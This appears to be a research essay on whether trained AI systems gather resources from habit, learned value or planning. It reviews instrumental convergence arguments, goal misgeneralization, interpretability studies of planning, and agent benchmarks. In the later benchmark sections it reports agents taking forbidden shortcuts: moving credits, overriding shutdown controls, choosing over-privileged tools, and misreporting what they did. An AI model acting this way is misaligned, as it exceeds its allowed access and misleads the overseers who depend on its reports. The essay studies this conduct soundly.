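The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides described organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximisers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, used their phrase as the title of a 2007 essay. A taste for sugar, for example, helped our ancestors get enough energy. Someone who eats chocolate today is not trying to have more descendants, and may still enjoy it after it starts to harm them.

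An AI system could likewise accumulate resources without representing any purpose, if training repeatedly strengthened whatever makes it gather them. The designers might reward gathering itself, or they might reward finished tasks that always require some gathering. The system could then end up gathering whenever it comes across a resource. In the second case, the habit would be especially easy to mistake for planning, because it did serve a purpose during training.

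Conditioned reinforcement is an intermediate possibility. Lind's simulated ravens came to value a stone because it had regularly led to food, and an AI system might come to value money or computing time because they had regularly led to reward. It would then seek them for their own sake, without working out what to do with them.

Omohundro agrees that evolution leaves animals with some irrational behaviour, since it tends to remove only the faults that competitors currently exploit. This is consistent with squirrels stealing glass balls from Christmas trees. But he expects a self-improving AI to look for faults that nobody has exploited yet and remove them. If he is right, a useless habit of accumulating should not last. But a system that can do this must already be good at planning, so the argument doesn't show that training produces planners. And a system that valued accumulation for its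 own sake would have no reason to see it as a fault.

### The training objective and the learned objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes the base objective, which training uses to adjust a system, from a mesa-objective, which the trained system itself pursues. On the paper's account, a system has a mesa-objective only if it searches through options for those that score well on an objective it represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it has no mesa-objective because it does not search for ways to do so.

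Suppose developers train a system to run a delivery van and reward it for completed deliveries. The system might learn to fill the tank whenever it passes a fuel station, it might come to value a full tank, or it might pursue deliveries and work out how much fuel they require. If a full tank always helps during training, all three versions can earn the same reward, so the developers cannot tell from the reward record which one they have.

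The developers may also have rewarded the wrong thing. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a system that was supposed to stack one Lego block on another. Its reward depended on the height of the block, and it learned to stand the block on end instead. Here the training objective differed from what the designers intended. In other cases the learned objective differs from the training objective, as may have happened with an agent that learned to open chests and then collected keys it didn't need.

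### How far training resembles evolution

The comparison here is about what makes a system accumulate things, not about copying an animal's abilities. Two engineering papers do borrow memory designs from animals. *Caching for the Future* (Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues, 2026) draws on jays, and *Coupled Control, Structured Memory, and Verifiable Action in Agentic AI* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) draws on squirrels. Borrowing these designs is not evidence about the motives of AI systems.

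Evolution and training both shape behaviour according to its results. Evolution works through differences in survival and reproduction. Training usually estimates how a small change in each of a network's weights (the numbers that set the strength of its connections) would affect its score, then adjusts all the weights slightly to improve that score. Both processes favour foresight only if it produces better results than a simpler mechanism. A habit is enough while conditions stay the same, as it is for animals, so narrow training favours something like instinct and broad training favours foresight.

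A second difference is how much the outer process can specify. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador described the genome as a bottleneck in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019). The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can hold about 6 billion bits. The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons with a thousand or more connections each. It takes about 37 bits to pick out one neuron among 100 billion, so a full list of connections would require about

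10¹¹ × 10³ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Genes must therefore specify general rules for building a brain, and any inherited behaviour has to be encoded within the genome's limited capacity. A squirrel can inherit an interest in hard, round objects, but not a list of every nut worth burying.

Training adjusts every weight directly, so a large network has room for many specific habits. This difference from animals favours learned habits and values over foresight, since the network has less need for one compact method that covers every case. It is only a weak consideration, because a network with room for habits could still learn to plan, and even a very large network cannot memorise a response to every situation.

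Animals also learn during their lives. A squirrel inherits the movements for burying a nut and later learns about thieves. In AI, training takes the place of both inheritance and learning during life. Training usually adjusts the same network that gathers a resource, according to the reward, so the network's history is more like that of Lind's ravens than that of a squirrel with its first nut. This favours learned value as an explanation for the origin of the tendency to gather resources.

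But developers often stop changing a system's weights before they put it to use. If gathering resources then stops being useful, the learned habit could persist like an instinct, whereas in an animal that is still learning, the losses would weaken it. The system may still respond to what happens within a task, as a language model responds to earlier parts of a conversation, but this does not change its weights.

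Training on human text has no close counterpart in squirrels or jays. A language model first learns to predict large amounts of writing, some of which explains why people save money, store food or buy spare parts. It can learn that money helps with most projects without ever being rewarded for getting any. Of the differences considered here, this one favours foresight most strongly, because it gives the system the knowledge that the convergence argument requires.

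A model trained on human text might also accumulate resources by imitating people. Bostrom notes that people often accumulate wealth to gain status, mates, friends and influence, and a model might copy this behavior without having any use for status. But the same text contains objections to greed and theft, and Thorstad argues that language models' grasp of morality makes them less likely than simple agents to pursue one goal at any cost. He supports this partly with an older model's answers to questions, which are weak evidence of how a system would behave if it could act on its own.

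### How much a planner would gather

Even if training produces an AI that plans, it may not accumulate many resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he would rather keep the time it would take. A superintelligent agent whose only goal was to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would have no reason to hoard resources, because hoarding would delay the delivery. Thorstad adds that agents usually have several goals. Money would be useful to him, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

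Gallow then considers an ideally rational agent whose desires are chosen at random. He assumes that every outcome is equally likely to suit the agent. In a single decision, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either of any two actions, even if one brings more resources. This result is less damaging to Bostrom's argument than it sounds, because it covers only one decision, and resources are mostly useful for what an agent can do later.

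Decisions made in several steps are therefore a better test, and here Gallow does find a bias towards actions that leave more choices for later. Suppose an agent is offered five prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, the agent has a one-in-five chance of taking the first prize and a four-in-five chance of waiting. Money can work the same way, because someone who hasn't spent it can still buy many different things.

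Gallow does not accept that a bias towards further choices amounts to a bias towards resources or survival. He imagines a game of Russian roulette in which a player who survives gets to choose again whether to go on, while a player who declines has no more choices. Other things being equal, the bias would favour playing, even though playing risks death. In the real world, though, an agent would usually have more choices if it stayed alive.

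In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the convergence argument. He develops several definitions of power and shows that, to different degrees, each describes something useful for most final goals. But he also proves that no such measure can rank every set of options without information about the goal. For example, if one option brings more money and another more time, we may need to know the agent's goal to predict its choice. Tarsney thinks predictions are more reliable for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. His defence therefore applies more to a system that could take control of a country than to an office assistant deciding how much computing time to request.

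Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, concentrates on how much an agent would gather. Bostrom's argument requires that gathering extreme amounts of resources makes the agent's goal more likely. Sharadin asks what we should compare it with, and argues that the claim is incomplete until we name an alternative:

P(goal | gathers an extreme amount) > P(goal | does the alternative)

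The inequality holds for almost any goal if the alternative is to gather nothing, but this is not very worrying, because an agent will rarely have to choose between extreme wealth and nothing. It would be alarming if it also held when the alternative is a moderate amount, but Sharadin says that it is false for many goals. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

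Bostrom had already described an agent for which this might not be true. It wants to make exactly 32 paperclips, and once it has made them, it can still use extra resources to check that it counted correctly. Suppose that it is 99% sure of success and that each check removes nine-tenths of its remaining doubt:

| Check | Chance of success afterwards | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.9 |
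| 2 | 99.99% | 0.09 |
| 3 | 99.999% | 0.009 |

If making a check is as bad for the agent as a drop of 0.05 percentage points in its chance of success, it will stop after two checks. If checks have no downside and it has nothing better to do, it will never stop. Sharadin's claim that a moderate amount is just as good is therefore too strong for an agent that is never completely certain. But the extra benefit may be tiny, and Sharadin thinks reasons of this kind are probably very weak.

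Bostrom argues that a superintelligence with no rivals could gather resources across much of the universe by building one self-copying spacecraft. He accepts that an agent without such technology, or one that faces equally powerful competitors, may often find that gathering more resources isn't worth the effort. Gallow replies that we can't assume the drawbacks are small without assuming something about what the agent wants, since a drawback is something the agent doesn't want. For example, an agent that loves calculating pi might hate to be interrupted. This objection is fair for some goals, but if the agent cares only about how many digits it eventually produces, an interruption that leads to many more digits is worth it.

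Most of this debate assumes that the agent is a rational planner. Tarsney assumes that it chooses whatever gives the best outcome on average, judged by its own preferences. Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that it has desires, and mentions that training for a task may make a desire to do that task more likely than a random desire. Even if the convergence argument were right about rational planners, we would still have to find out whether a particular trained system is one.

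### New resources and useless ones

The three versions of the delivery system would behave differently if conditions changed after training:

| What the system learned | The van now runs on electricity | The last delivery is finished |
|---|---|---|
| To fill up at fuel stations | Ignores the charging points | Still fills up when it passes a station |
| To value a full tank | Charges the battery only if it treats this as similar | Goes on trying to keep the tank full |
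| To complete deliveries, with fuel as a means | Charges the battery | Stops, unless it expects to need more |

An instinct or habit, such as a squirrel's food caching, may be limited to familiar resources. A planner can recognise the value of something it has never used, and *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) predicts that such systems will explore for new resources, eventually in space. If an AI system began gathering a new kind of resource as soon as that resource became useful, this would therefore be some evidence of foresight.

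A test with a new resource would not be conclusive, because habits can spread to similar things. Squirrels treat glass balls as nuts, and a network trained on human text may treat money, computing credits and access rights as similar even though they look nothing alike. A habit of accumulating could therefore extend much further in the network than it does in a squirrel. A better test would use a resource that has nothing in common with earlier ones except that it serves the current goal.

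Gathering by habit is also less likely to stop once there is enough. The rats that kept caching food where it spoiled had no use for those stores, and a system that gathers by habit might likewise continue after its task is done. A planner has a reason to stop when more would not help. Stopping is therefore good evidence against a blind habit, but a system that continues may still be planning, since it might be preparing for another task or checking its paperclips again.

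A system may also combine a learned value with an ability to plan. People's taste for sweetness is an adaptation, but they used foresight to build sugar plantations. Similarly, a delivery system that valued a full tank for its own sake could plan how to obtain fuel from places it had never visited, and would still try to fill its tank after the last delivery. It would pass a test for planning even though it accumulated fuel because of a value left over from training. Researchers could identify such a system only by testing separately how it gets fuel and whether it still seeks fuel that serves no other goal.

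## Experiments on trained AI systems: collecting by habit and planning ahead

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an early example of a trained agent that gathers more than it can use. The researchers trained neural networks to play a simple video game set in mazes containing keys and chests. The agent picked up a key by touching it and used up one key for each chest it opened. It got a reward for every chest but nothing for the keys. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

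The agent still routinely went out of its way to pick up all the keys before opening the last chest, which only delayed its reward. Training discounted rewards by 0.1% per step of delay, so a 100-step detour made a chest worth about 10% less. Occasionally the agent even tried to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen, and left the remaining chests closed. Langosco and colleagues do not count how often these things happened, but they saw the same general behaviour in agents they had trained separately.

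The numbers in a later version of the game, from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), help to explain this. In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values only chests and one that also values keys will both collect 3 keys and open 3 chests. In a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests, the first agent needs only 3 keys, while the second has a reason to collect all 10. Training where keys are scarce therefore does little to discourage an agent from valuing keys for their own sake. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys partly because they were easier to get than opened chests.

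Training had produced accumulation that served no purpose in the new mazes, like a squirrel's interest in glass balls. Unlike the laboratory rats that kept storing food where it spoiled, the agent had no chance to learn better, because the researchers tested it without further training. Slightly more varied training might also have prevented the problem. In another of the games, agents learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin they were supposed to collect had always been. They were much better at finding the coin if it had been somewhere else in just 2% of the training levels.

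We also don't know whether the key collector valued keys or merely tended to move towards them. In Lind's learning model the two go together, but in the coin game they did not. Each network in that game had one part that chose moves and another that estimated future reward. The estimate was highest just before the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers made the wall passable, the coin game's agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, leaving behind the spot with the highest estimate. The key collector may also have had a tendency without a matching value, or it may have planned efficient routes to as many keys as possible. We can tell only that it was not collecting the extra keys in order to open chests.

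### Reading a plan in Sokoban

Similar training can produce planning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network had no built-in model of the game or procedure for searching through possible moves, and it learned from rewards over 250 million moves.

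Each of the network's three layers holds 32 numbers for each square of the 8-by-8 board and updates them three times before every move. Bush and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict from a weighted sum of a square's numbers which way the agent would next push a box off that square, if it ever did. Another probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. They trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. Probes given only the board did far worse, so the successful ones were using information in the network and not just computing the answer from the board.

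The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network changed some routes that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra updates, the predictions became more accurate, as we would expect if the network were still working out its route.

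To test whether the network used this information, Bush and colleagues altered it. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short one. The researchers added the pattern that the probe associated with "never" to the numbers for the squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for the direction that route takes. As a control, they added random patterns of similar size. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

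| Layer altered | Walks the long way: probe's pattern | Walks the long way: random pattern | Pushes the box the long way: probe's pattern | Pushes the box the long way: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns gave very uneven results, but on average the probes' patterns worked much better in every layer. Part of the effect may come from discouraging the agent from taking the short route, since the researchers marked those squares at every step. However, the agent still had to navigate the rest of the long route, and in the published examples its predicted route changed along with its behaviour. The predictions also became readable at about the same point in training as the agent began to benefit from extra time. Together, these results are good evidence that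 the agent's moves depend on a plan. The chickadee recordings did not include a comparable test, because the researchers read the birds' memories without altering them.

Lind's simulated ravens, like the Sokoban network, learned from reward without a model of the world, but unlike the network they did not plan, so how an agent learned is a poor guide to whether it acts from habit. However, the Sokoban network plans for boxes and targets already on the board, much as the chimpanzee Julia looked several keys ahead for food she already wanted. Its layout, with a set of numbers for every square, also suits this puzzle unusually well. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a more general agent would learn to plan in a more general environment.

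### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, sometimes picks a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it could instead improvise until it needs the rhyme. When the researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

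The Anthropic researchers had trained a second network to approximate the model's internal calculations with 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable idea such as rabbits. They worked backwards from the last word of the couplet to see which features had contributed to it. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

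They then changed the activity of these features. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts that with "rabbit" suppressed, the line ended with "a powerful habit". They also suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green", which affected the last word only if they did it at the line break. The "rabbit" features also influenced words in the middle of the line, favouring comparisons beginning with "like a", so the model was building a line that led to its rhyme. When the researchers added a word in this way in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

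Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they studied, and their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Planning of this kind also seems to be less common in other models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count something as a plan only if it causes the planned word and shapes the words leading up to it. They tested Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Asked to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model wrote "an" because it was about to write "accountant", and suppressing the accountant features made "an" less likely. In couplets, the researchers could change the rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models, but the lines these models then wrote led up to the new rhyme no better than the original lines did.

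*What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning in 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Stricter tests in *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found less of it. In the largest model of each of three families, Ma and Rui could identify the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. They replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B, where it worked up to 63% of the time. The others, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, relied on the last word of the first line throughout and hardly used the rhyme information at the line break.

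Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, made a similar swap in models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the swap. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the Haiku result applies, not as a refutation. The small models' failure also fits Hanna and Ameisen's finding that planning increases with model size. At most, though, these experiments show planning over a single line of verse, for a rhyme that the task already requires.

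### Money, computing power and access

The Sokoban and rhyming experiments tested planning but did not involve gathering resources. Other researchers have tested whether language model agents take money, computing power or access that they should not have or do not need. The meaning of these results depends on whether the prompt encouraged the behaviour, the model wrote out a reason for it, or neither.

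InstrumentalEval (He et al., 2025) was one of the first such tests. Its 76 tasks cover behaviours that the instrumental convergence argument predicts. Of these, hacking into computers and self-replication are the closest to gathering resources. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave these tasks to OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies from successive stages of training. A second AI model judged whether each answer contained the relevant kind of reasoning.

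The share of such answers was 25% after the model had learned from example answers and 38% after a stage that taught it which answers people prefer. It peaked at 46% early in the last stage, which rewarded correct answers in areas such as maths and coding, then fell to 12% by the end. Training by reward therefore did not steadily increase how often this model wrote about seizing power or avoiding shutdown. The height of the peak is uncertain because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at that point, hardly better than guessing. The test also measures only what the model writes in response to a scenario, so the model never acquires anything.

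In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) instead let agents act in simulated workplaces. Each of seven tasks had an official procedure and a shortcut that the prompt did not mention. In one task, the agent could cover a budget shortfall by moving credits from another team. In others, it could run a job on graphics processors under an account with a higher quota, or transfer tokens into a restricted reserve so that an audit would pass. The remaining tasks mostly involved overriding maintenance or shutdown controls.

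Ten models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models were responsible for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did it. Moving another team's credits was among the three tasks that produced 73 of the 86 cases. The processor quota was among the other four, which produced only 13 between them. The researchers also varied the conditions:

| Condition | Shortcuts taken in 210 runs |
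|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, but with the task described as critical | 4 |
| Rules about the shortcut vague | 14 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The agents evidently responded to whether the shortcut would help. They almost never took it when it was allowed but useless, and they took it most often when they could not finish the task any other way. Telling them the task was critical made no difference. The reasons the agents wrote fit this pattern. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the 86 cases and classed 83 as shortcuts aimed at the task. In 78 of these, the agent connected the shortcut with the task in its text, and in 74 it had tried the official route first.

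This is taking without permission, but it may not be accumulation. In one run with the official route blocked, the model GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and transferred exactly 500. GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. The benchmark records whether an agent took the shortcut but not whether it took more than it needed, so an agent that stockpiled credits would get the same score as one that took only enough to cover a shortfall.

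Prompts can greatly change such results. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hopman and colleagues, who found little scheming in realistic situations but much more after adding a few lines that encouraged the model to act on its own initiative. Other tests have shown that models can acquire resources when researchers prompt them to. These tests are useful for measuring ability, but they are weak evidence of what a model would do without such prompting.

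The closest thing to habitual gathering is using tools that give more access than a task needs. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave eleven models 544 tasks, each with six tools, any one of which was enough to complete the task. Three tools gave narrow access and three gave broad access. For instance, to find a date in a calendar, an agent could use a tool that read only the calendar or one that could also open emails and files. The researchers also made narrow tools fail temporarily with faults unrelated to access, such as connection errors.

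Six of the eleven models used a broad tool in more than 30% of tasks while narrow ones were still available. The rate was 65% for the small model Qwen3-8B and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Failures made models more likely to choose a broad tool. GPT-5.2 started with one in only 5 tasks, but switched to one after trying one narrow tool in 13 tasks and after trying two in 35. Random choice among the untried tools would explain little of this sevenfold increase, since the share that were broad rose only from a half to three-quarters as narrow tools were used up.

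Agents could choose overly powerful tools without wanting access for its own sake. An agent may have learned to try something stronger when a tool fails, whether or not more access would help. Other agents may not know which tools are powerful. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that labelling tools with their privilege reduced unnecessary use of broad tools in every model that had used them this way at a measurable rate, while irrelevant labels did not. After failures, however, the labels often only delayed the switch to a broader tool. *FORTIS* (2026) describes another mistake, in which a model asked to deal with several items picks a tool that covers all of them, although it could use a narrow tool on each in turn.

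### What written reasoning can prove

An agent's text can show that it had the information needed for a plan. In 69 of the 83 shortcut cases, the agent had opened the policy or another document stating the limits before it acted. The text can also influence the action, because what a language model has already written becomes part of its input. A model that writes "we are 500 credits short" and then transfers 500 may well be acting on that sentence.

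But it might have transferred the credits anyway. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 clearly didn't match how it had computed the answer. One set of features computed a rough sum of about 92, another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. It had learned to describe addition from people's descriptions, separately from learning to add. An agent could similarly learn from human writing how to justify taking extra resources, and give that justification for something it does out of habit.

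The agents in the workplace tests sometimes described their own actions wrongly. One Gemini model called an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved", and another changed the shutdown controls and then reported that it had left them alone. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that such mismatches do not prove deliberate deception. But when an agent is wrong about what it did, its account of why it did it is hard to trust.

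A lack of written reasoning is also weak evidence of habit. Haiku chose "rabbit" in advance without writing a plan, so an agent that gathers resources without explaining why may still be planning. Researchers could learn more by editing the agent's written reasoning and letting it continue. If the agent stops taking credits after they delete the sentence about the shortfall, that sentence probably mattered. If it still takes credits, the sentence was unnecessary, though the model might have worked out the same reason again internally.

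### Comparing the agents with animals

Of the four cases that could separate instinct, learning and foresight in animals, these experiments provide the most evidence about gathering that is no longer useful. The key collector kept gathering, as an animal acting on instinct would. The workplace agents almost never took a useless shortcut, even though they had no earlier losses in the same task to learn from, which fits foresight better than trial and error. However, a learned rule such as "get more credits when the budget is short" could produce the same restraint if making the credits useless also removed the shortage.

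The evidence on new resources is weaker. The key collector chased the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, but they looked like the keys it had already encountered. The workplace agents used credits on the first occasion, in a company they had never encountered. This is less impressive than similar behavior in a jay would be, because language models are trained on a lot of text about budgets and these credits worked in a familiar way. A better test would involve a resource that the agent could learn how to use only from the documents it was given.

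AI agents do not get hungry, so the nearest equivalent to a conflict with present appetite is giving up a reward now for a larger one later. The key collector delayed opening chests to gather more keys, which might look like patience to anyone who did not know that the keys were useless. The ravens that passed up a small piece of food for a bottle cap raised the same difficulty. None of these studies tested an agent without any experience of scarcity. Keys were scarce throughout the collector's training, and language models have at least been trained on text about shortages.

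### An experiment modelled on the jay study

The 2021 study of Eurasian jays used alternating foods to separate planning from compensation. A similar schedule could make habit and planning predict opposite choices in an AI agent. Suppose the agent works at three sites, visiting each three times in rotation. On each visit, it does a thousand jobs that all need the same resource, either processor time or disk space. At each site, the resource alternates between visits. The agent learns throughout, so it has time to form habits, but it can get a resource only when a job needs it.

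After the ninth visit, the researchers stop all learning. For the first time, the agent can reserve resources in advance, for one more visit to each site. It has a log of its past visits and a notice that the pattern will continue.

| Site | Needed on past visits | Needed next | A habit favours | A planner reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Processor time, disk space, processor time | Disk space | Processor time | Disk space |
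| K2 | Disk space, processor time, disk space | Processor time | Disk space | Processor time |
| K3 | Processor time, disk space, processor time | Disk space | Processor time | Disk space |

Suppose each habit starts with a strength of 0.5, which moves halfway to 1 after a visit where the resource was useful and halves after a visit where it wasn't. At K1, the habit of taking processor time goes from 0.5 to 0.75, then 0.375, then 0.69, while the habit of taking disk space ends at 0.31. The agent therefore favours processor time just when the next jobs need disk space. An agent choosing between the two at random would have a one in eight chance of matching the planner at all three sites.

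The researchers could repeat this with hundreds of new copies of the network, changing the names of the sites and resources each time, and record each copy's first choice. The jay study, by comparison, had only six birds in each experiment.

The same set-up could test for accumulation. If each job needs ten units and the agent loses a little reward for every unit it reserves, a planner should reserve about ten units per job, while a habitual gatherer might take far more. If the notice also lists K2 as closed, a planner should reserve nothing there. If it lists a permit the agent has never used as a requirement for K3, a planner can get the permit, but an agent acting only on a habit learned from gathering processor time and disk space would have no reason to.

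A language model might pass the test by treating the notice as an instruction, or by copying how people write about schedules. Researchers could check this by looking for a representation in the network of what K1 will need next and altering it, as Bush and colleagues altered the route in Sokoban. If the agent then reserves processor time instead of disk space, its choice depends on what it expects K1 to need. An agent that plans in this experiment may still gather by habit elsewhere.

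Failure would be harder to interpret, because an agent might plan well but not understand the alternation. The jays may have had the same trouble, and researchers could not ask them what they understood. With an AI agent, researchers can ask separate copies what K1 will need next. If these copies correctly answer "disk space" while the others keep reserving processor time, the agent is probably gathering by habit despite what it knows. The rats similarly seemed to cache without using what they knew.
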